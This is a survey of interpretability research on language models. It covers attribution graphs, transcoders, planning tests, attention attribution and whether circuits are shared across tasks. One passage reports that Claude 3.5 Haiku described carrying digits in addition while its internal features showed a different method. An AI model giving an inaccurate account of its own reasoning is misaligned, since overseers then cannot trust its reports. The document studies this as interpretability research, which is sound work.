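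Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues make the edge weights positive, scale those entering each node to add up to 1, and sum each node's influence along every path to the output. CAGE uses the same sum for sentences. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so they group features by hand. For example, in a prompt that calls for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. They group the three together because only the word's first letter matters for this task.

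Error nodes have no inputs, so any path that leads back to one stops there. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score also gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), which introduced a new transcoder design, reports a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 on 100 prompts, which means that more than a third of the influence came from error nodes.

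Other researchers can apply the method to open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, 2025) describes Circuit Tracer, a public library that supports small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The words "capital" and "Dallas" could get high attribution scores in either case.

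The graph contains a two-step route in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. It also contains direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed each group of features in the original model:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
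| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The replacement is the most convincing result because disrupting the model would not by itself produce the right capital of another state, though it might explain why suppressing features makes "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Replacing the Texas features with those of a place that isn't a US state also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

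Effects on other features are weaker evidence than effects on the model's output. The intervention procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the output as the most important test.

The same two steps appear in other models. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, studied Gemma 2 2B on 100 similar questions. Labelling a graph by hand can take one to two hours, so they had GPT-5 mini describe the features and sort them into groups, which cost about five cents for a small graph. In 97 of the 100 graphs, there was a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activation made it more likely. But on arithmetic prompts, the automatic labels were too coarse to show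 the known structure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole process using MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, and found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Two-digit addition

Features involved in addition are easier to label because researchers can test them on every sum in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how each feature of Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then built an attribution graph for 36 + 59.

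In simplified form, the graph has two parallel paths. In the first, which estimates the size of the answer, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which determines the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The interventions support this separation. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimation path but not the last-digit path.

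The experiments are good evidence for two separate paths, but the graph isn't enough to predict exactly what happens when one of them fails. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it wouldn't explain the 91 that the model gave when the researchers suppressed "ends in 9", since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and to add by a separate process. The features and interventions are evidence against the method the model described, whereas the shop till's scores couldn't show whether it carried digits.

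The last-digit feature also works outside explicit sums. The journal *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number. In a citation of volume 36, the feature helps the model predict the year, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### Planned rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

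When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green". The same changes at other tokens did not affect the last word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and suppressing them led to wording that suited "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The model could do this even when the word broke the rhyme, as when it followed a line ending in "light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

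The published cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases show that the mechanisms they describe exist in this model, but not how common they are.

### Conditions for calling something planning

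A feature for a later word is not enough to establish planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that researchers could probably decode the future outputs of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this requires no planning. They propose two conditions:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write it.
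- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that fits it.

Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". The representation meets the first condition if it later makes the model write "Austin". It probably doesn't meet the second, because the model would write "is" next whichever city was the capital.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected word is "accountant", so the model should first write "an". All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but only the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a".

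The graphs for the largest model contained features for "accountant" that activated features for saying "a" or "an". If the graphs are right, weakening the "accountant" features should make "an" less likely, and strengthening them should make it more likely. Setting such features to zero reduced the probability of "an" on prompts the models had got right. Multiplying them by five raised that probability on prompts the models had got wrong, whereas multiplying random features didn't help. The changes had almost no effect when the right word was "a", which the models choose by default.

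Even if the "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly, that can't explain the result by itself. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing all the other features, the effects were much weaker.

For rhyming couplets, the models met only the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is a substantial effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without intervention.

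To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the model had written with and without the intervention and removed the last word of each. They then had the model complete these lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had adapted the earlier words to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the lines written under the intervention, but it did so about equally often for both sets.

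The graphs suggest a simpler method, in which features that detect the approaching end of the second line cause Qwen 3 14B to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it needs. The model can therefore write rhyming lines with little of the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so good rhymes alone are weak evidence of planning.

This negative result has limits because the automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and some of the larger models' results leaned slightly towards backward planning. In ordinary prose, steering the models towards a particular word sometimes made them write a phrase that led up to it, such as "in the night", and larger models did this more often.

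### Explaining where attention goes

Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to the position that information came from. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

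Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with a method called QK attribution, after the queries and keys that determine attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for two positions depends on a product of their residual streams. Writing each stream as a sum of features therefore splits the score into pairs:

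score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here *i* indexes the features at the attending position, and *j* indexes those at the position it might attend to. Each feature has an activation a and a direction v, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. A large positive term means that its pair of features makes the head attend more to the second position.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the pairs show that the relevant heads attend to any name, and especially to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the heads most involved, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

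They also studied how the model judges whether a banana is yellow. Some heads respond when the colour fits the object, and others respond when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

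QK attribution explains the score for one pair of positions, but attention weights also depend on competition from all the other positions, so a researcher still has to look for important competitors by hand. Because a signal can pass through many sequences of heads between distant layers, Kamath and colleagues tracked features in the residual stream at every layer instead of using transcoders. This makes connections through MLP blocks nonlinear, and they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

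### Explaining a substitute model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model that the analyst built, which may reach the same output as the original by different steps. The error nodes make the two outputs match on one prompt, but they don't ensure that the two models respond to changes in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

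Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation look shorter than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides steps that the original model may take.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a toy model whose computation is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same results, and the usual penalty for active features encouraged this. Preliminary evidence suggests that the transcoder's circuits differ from the model's in similar ways in real language models.

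This bias removes intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to have created the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph. But it could exaggerate the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that look like a memorised shortcut. Better experiments can reduce such doubts, though whether explaining a substitute model also explains the original is partly a philosophical question.

A graph can also omit what matters most. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity is important. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know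 why those features were off.

### Features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, even though researchers adopted transcoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They call a feature a neuron feature if both its input and output weights closely match those of the same neuron. Neuron features are a minority of each transcoder's features, but in late layers they generally account for around half or more of all feature activations.

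Three further results suggest that neuron features are the most reliable part of a transcoder:

- Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in the second transcoder, and nearly half of these were neuron features. In most smaller transcoders, neuron features were the majority of those that reappeared.
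- They compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the MLP block and of the transcoder. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for its neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for the other features.
- In one type of transcoder, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting weights throughout training.

They also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. Most of the transcoder features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream were copies of those neurons. Removing the copies' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while the other features had no strong effect.

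This supports *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that researchers can build useful circuits directly from neurons. But neurons cannot always replace transcoders. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, whereas almost no neurons were. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, while transcoder features combined a few neurons into a clearer representation of the colour.

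The main results concern transcoders that cover one layer each. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only two cross-layer transcoders, both for small models, and call that evidence preliminary. The features in the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku could differ. For the open models, though, a clear label on a feature doesn't show that the original MLP block uses that feature as a unit, especially if it disappears when researchers retrain the transcoder.

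### Feature scores and steering effects

The methods used to score tokens can also score features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such scores predict the effect of changing a feature. They used film reviews and GPT-2 small, with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations at one point in a model rather than imitating an MLP block.

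First, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict from the features whether a review was positive. They then scored each feature's contribution to the classifiers' predictions using integrated gradients (a version of input × gradient) and SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values). Finally, they strengthened 116 features one at a time in GPT-2 and measured how this changed the difference in logits between "wonderful" and "awful".

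The scores only weakly predicted the size of the change. For the linear classifier, where all three methods give the same scores, the rank correlation was 0.26. For the neural network, it was 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.20 for input × gradient, which was not statistically significant. None of the methods predicted whether strengthening a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful". The linear classifier's raw weights predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.41.

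For the neural network, the three methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that their scores reflect causal effects.

The results may be weak partly because the scores explain the classifiers, while the interventions affect GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". Averaging the scores over many reviews also lost information about direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features in single reviews, the scores for that review predicted the direction better than the averages did, though still weakly.

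The scores in an attribution graph come from the language model's own weights, combined with those of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in their graphs and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The GPT-2 experiment is therefore stronger evidence against explaining a language model through a separate classifier than against attribution graphs.

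## Comparing explanations across tasks

Most attribution scores are calculated for a single prompt or averaged over many. Neither kind shows whether a model handles every example of a task, or two different tasks, in the same way. To find out, researchers compare the parts of the model that score highly on different prompts, and test whether the parts that matter for one task also matter for another.

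### From single prompts to a task

One procedure comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani:

1. Score every part of the model on each prompt separately.
2. Keep the highest-scoring parts on each prompt, for example the top 10%. These form the prompt's circuit Cᵢ.
3. Choose a threshold, such as 50%. The task's circuit S, also called a consensus circuit, contains every part that appears in at least that share of the prompts' circuits.

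Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To compare two tasks with circuits A and B, researchers usually calculate the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the top-scoring parts on four prompts are {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,b,c} and {a,c,e}. Part a appears on all four prompts, b and c on three each, and d and e on one each. With a threshold of 50%, the task's circuit is {a,b,c}. It covers all of the first and third prompts' circuits and two-thirds of each of the other two, so reuse is (1 + ⅔ + 1 + ⅔) / 4 = 0.83. If another task's circuit is {a,b,f}, the two circuits share two of their four distinct parts, so their overlap is 0.5.

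The threshold makes a big difference. At 100%, only part a would remain, and reuse would fall to 0.33.

Reuse and overlap count parts without measuring what the parts do, so Li and Subramani added an ablation test. They removed each task's circuit from the model and measured accuracy on every task:

specificity gap = (drop on a task without its own circuit) − (average drop on that task without another task's circuit)

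If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is only 5 points. The addition circuit matters for addition, but the other circuits matter almost as much on average.

### Attention in different language tasks

Earlier comparisons used simpler tools. Most evidence in the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output came from tasks in which the model classifies a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suspected that the results would not hold for other tasks. They made recurrent networks give every word equal attention, either from the start of training or only after training, and measured performance on three kinds of task. The table gives one example of each kind, with accuracy for the first two and a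 translation quality score for the third.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal attention from the start | Equal attention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Translating English into German | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

The film-review model barely needs its attention weights. The sentence-pair model does no better than chance without them, since it chooses among three answers.

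Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to what the attention weights depend on. In a review, the weight on a word depends only on the review, so they argue that attention acts as a fixed filter. With two texts, the weight on a word in one text also depends on the other, and the model has to pick out what is relevant to that pair. In translation, the weights also depend on how much of the translation the model has produced.

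A conclusion about attention based on film reviews therefore doesn't carry over to translation. But a model's performance can depend on its attention weights even if they are a poor guide to which words it used, so the experiment doesn't show that the weights are faithful explanations in the harder tasks.

### Two tasks with the same heads

Circuits allow a closer comparison because researchers can check whether the same attention heads do the same jobs in different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect object task with one about coloured objects. In a typical prompt for the second task, there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

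The study used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the new task. All the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 Small were also active in GPT-2 Medium. The main difference was that GPT-2 Medium had a negative mover head that attended only to the repeated name and made the model less likely to predict it, which helps the model find the right answer.

Merullo and colleagues then traced the circuit for coloured objects with path patching. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy a word from the prompt to the output, but the steps in between differ. On the indirect object task, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. On coloured objects, "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object in the question and steer the copying heads towards its colour. When the researchers blocked the content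 gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two resulting circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads, an overlap of 78%. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appeared only in the indirect object circuit, and three content gatherers appeared only in the other. Merullo and colleagues read this as evidence that the model solves both tasks with largely the same steps, though they acknowledge having no exact way to quantify overlap.

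The researchers also tried to repair the weaker circuit. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The copying heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

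The 93.7% result shows that the link between the inhibition heads and the copying heads works on two very different kinds of prompt, which is stronger evidence of a shared step than the 78% overlap. The result isn't evidence that the model normally solves the task this way, because the researchers had to supply the heads with information about which colours were wrong.

### Circuits that recur but are not specific

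Li and Subramani looked for the same kind of reuse on a larger scale. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, they extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others.

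They scored the parts at two levels of detail with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that estimate the effects of patching. Component circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of these. Neuron circuits consist of individual MLP neurons, and each model has between about 229,000 and 350,000 of them. The results below are for the top 10% of parts and a threshold of 50%.

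| Circuit | Scoring method | Median reuse within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. But with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits, by contrast, mostly affect their own task, but the neurons that recur make up only a small part of what the model uses on any one prompt.

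Boolean logic was an exception. Its component circuit had high reuse, but removing it hurt performance only slightly more than removing random components did, so a component can recur on every prompt without being important. The indirect object task was another exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on that task.

The component circuits for different tasks contain mostly the same parts, so they are not specific to one task. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, while the circuits EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

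Many of the components that the tasks share are MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads gave nearly eight times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt. The other two attended to the words that mattered in each task.

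Li and Subramani also checked whether the components that two circuits don't share are what distinguish the tasks. They compared the tasks in pairs, using only components that appeared on every prompt, and removed those exclusive to one of the two. For most tasks, this hurt performance on the other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

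In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This is preliminary evidence from one model, but it suggests that using a smaller unit of analysis makes circuits more specific but worse at describing the task.

### Shared parts and shared algorithms

Two tasks can have a high overlap even if they share no computation. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and represents even more features. Suppose that addition uses features p and q of a block, while science questions use features r and s of the same block. The overlap is then 1 when measured in blocks but 0 when measured in features.

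Some parts of a model may also be necessary for every task. For instance, an early MLP block might turn tokens into a form that later layers can use. In Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment, all three games needed many of the same transistors, so the lists of important transistors for each game would overlap a great deal, even though the games are different programs.

Li and Subramani criticise earlier studies, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, for treating shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether every other task needs those components too. The criticism only partly applies to Merullo and colleagues. They traced only attention heads, so all-purpose MLP blocks can't explain the 25 shared heads. They also worked out what the heads do, and they point to a circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small that shares essentially no heads with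 the indirect object circuit. But they did not remove the shared heads and measure the damage to unrelated tasks.

Low specificity may instead be a real property of the model. Li and Subramani suggest that training may produce general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, that the model applies to many tasks. This could help explain how models handle tasks they haven't seen before. If they are right, there is no reason to expect each task to have its own circuit, and the shared parts are worth studying for their own sake.

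Both views are compatible with the results. The components shared across tasks can be a starting point for studying what a model's computations have in common. But a list of components that applies equally well to science questions does little to explain how the model adds. It is also of little help in changing a single behaviour, since editing one of those components may change many others.

### Several mechanisms in one task

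A task's name can also cover prompts that the model handles in different ways. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first tested whether circuit methods would reveal such differences. They mixed addition prompts with prompts about objects in boxes. A box prompt might describe a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the" for the model to complete. They used EAP-IG to find one circuit for the whole mixture in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

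| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. The method had combined two circuits into one. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. An analyst who saw only the mixed circuit's high faithfulness might wrongly conclude that the model has one mechanism for everything in the dataset.

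These circuits look specific, unlike the component circuits of Li and Subramani. One reason is that Rai and colleagues scored connections, which can differ even when two tasks use the same components. Another is that they tested specificity differently. They kept a circuit and replaced everything else, whereas Li and Subramani removed a circuit and kept everything else. A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose two tasks need the same early MLP blocks, and each also needs some connections of its own. Removing either circuit removes the shared blocks and breaks both tasks, but neither circuit can do the other task by itself because it lacks that task's own connections.

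Rai and colleagues then made 32 variants of four tasks that kept the task the same but changed the wording, the difficulty or the type of item. For example, an indirect object prompt might have three names instead of two, or letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if it was less faithful there than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

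| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both do | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. When only one circuit in a pair transfers, its mechanism may include everything the other variant needs, or the two mechanisms may overlap.

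Overlap did not distinguish pairs that transferred in both directions from pairs that transferred in only one, as the median overlap was almost the same for both. Overlap was more informative when the researchers changed one thing gradually, as they did with Qwen by varying which object in the list the prompt asked about. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, while the circuits for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 0.41. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about the first object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

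Rai and colleagues propose a method that scores the connections on each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and then finds a separate circuit for each group. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 Small, it produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For four of these pairs, the new circuits clearly worked on different variants, and for one the pattern was weaker. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven pairs.

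For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses to test. This seems right, because the scores separate prompts reliably only when the differences are large.

### Phantom specialisation

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompt were in the model's training data. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target.

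They used four word-frequency bands and a control condition with words from all four. For each condition, they drew three fresh samples of words and searched for a circuit on each sample in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, tries removing connections one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the output.

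At first, the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the connections, and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. Circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones.

However, the circuits also changed when the researchers repeated the search within the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. The gap was real but tiny, between 0.013 and 0.032 in all five models. Most of the difference between two circuits came from repeating the search with new words. Someone who had run each search only once might take an overlap of 0.37 as evidence of two mechanisms.

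Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one band did anything special for that band. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added those specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band itself

For example, if connections found only for rare words raise accuracy by 50 points on rare words and by 48 points on other words, the transfer efficiency is 96%. Specialised connections should give a much lower figure. The measured efficiency ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Connections still helped slightly more on the band they were found for, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of values from a corrupted prompt.

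In all the models except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that they were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function phantom specialisation. They attribute it to a model having several routes that can do the same work. A method that removes connections one by one has to keep some of these routes, and small differences between prompts can determine which.

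A negative result like this could also mean that the tests are too weak to detect specialisation. To check, the researchers trained small Transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those six, the same tests found differences in both structure and function.

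A shorter study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, but the conclusion is still limited to fairly small models and simple tasks. The researchers did not test whether the bands differ at particular token positions or in the features inside a component, and their tests could have missed very small differences in accuracy.

Phantom specialisation doesn't contradict the results of Rai and colleagues, because changing how common a word is leaves the copying procedure the same, whereas adding a third name may require a different one. However, one-way transfer, which accounts for 86 of their 136 pairs, also occurred in the Pythia models without any sign of separate mechanisms. In those models, the circuits that transferred better were also larger. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so size doesn't explain their one-way transfer, but it is still weaker evidence of separate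 mechanisms than failure to transfer in both directions.

### Using one task's scores on another

Transfer tests are more informative when the researcher chooses the important parts of the model on one task and tests those same parts on the next. Searching for a new set of parts on each task would show only that the search works on each task.

Arora and colleagues compared tasks using Matryoshka Attribution, which learns an order in which to add components to a circuit. They learned the order on one task and used it to build circuits for another in Llama 3.1 8B. Transfer worked well between addition, subtraction and a task involving months. The same two attention heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, ranked high for all three tasks. Earlier work on arithmetic had also identified these heads.

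Transfer between two tasks tended to work better when their scores were more strongly correlated. Similar scores were therefore a useful guide here, although overlap had hardly distinguished the variants that Rai and colleagues studied. A correlation uses the scores of all the components, while overlap only considers which ones are selected. The comparison was also easier because it included largely unrelated tasks as well as closely related ones.

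In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested a fixed set of heads on prompts that looked nothing like those used to choose the set. The original prompts contained a mix of 200 Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As. They changed the number of Bs and measured how this shifted Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. Neither answer was correct, so they aimed only to find the heads through which the count affected the output. Removing between 1 and 12 heads eliminated 66% to 92% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols.

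In the new task, the model read sixteen reports in ordinary English, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. The researchers removed eight heads that they had chosen using only symbol prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they removed random heads from the same layers.

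The heads clearly matter in both settings, but what they do is less clear. They might compare amounts of evidence or, since both tasks use "yes" and "no" as answers, they might just make one of those words more likely based on what earlier parts of the model have computed. Testing a version of the English task with different answer words would help distinguish these possibilities.

Transfer was less reliable between prompts that differed only in the order of their symbols. The researchers patched eight heads chosen for one order into prompts with another, and scored how closely this reproduced the effect of changing the count. A score of 1 means an exact match, 0 means no better than not patching, and a negative score means worse than not patching. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. The apparent similarity of two sets of prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether the same heads matter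 for both.

### Patterns that mark faulty reasoning

Researchers can also compare tasks by checking whether a model's mistakes show up in the same way in each task's attribution graphs. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built a graph of transcoder features for each step. They summarised each graph with statistics such as how many features were active, how strongly they responded and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

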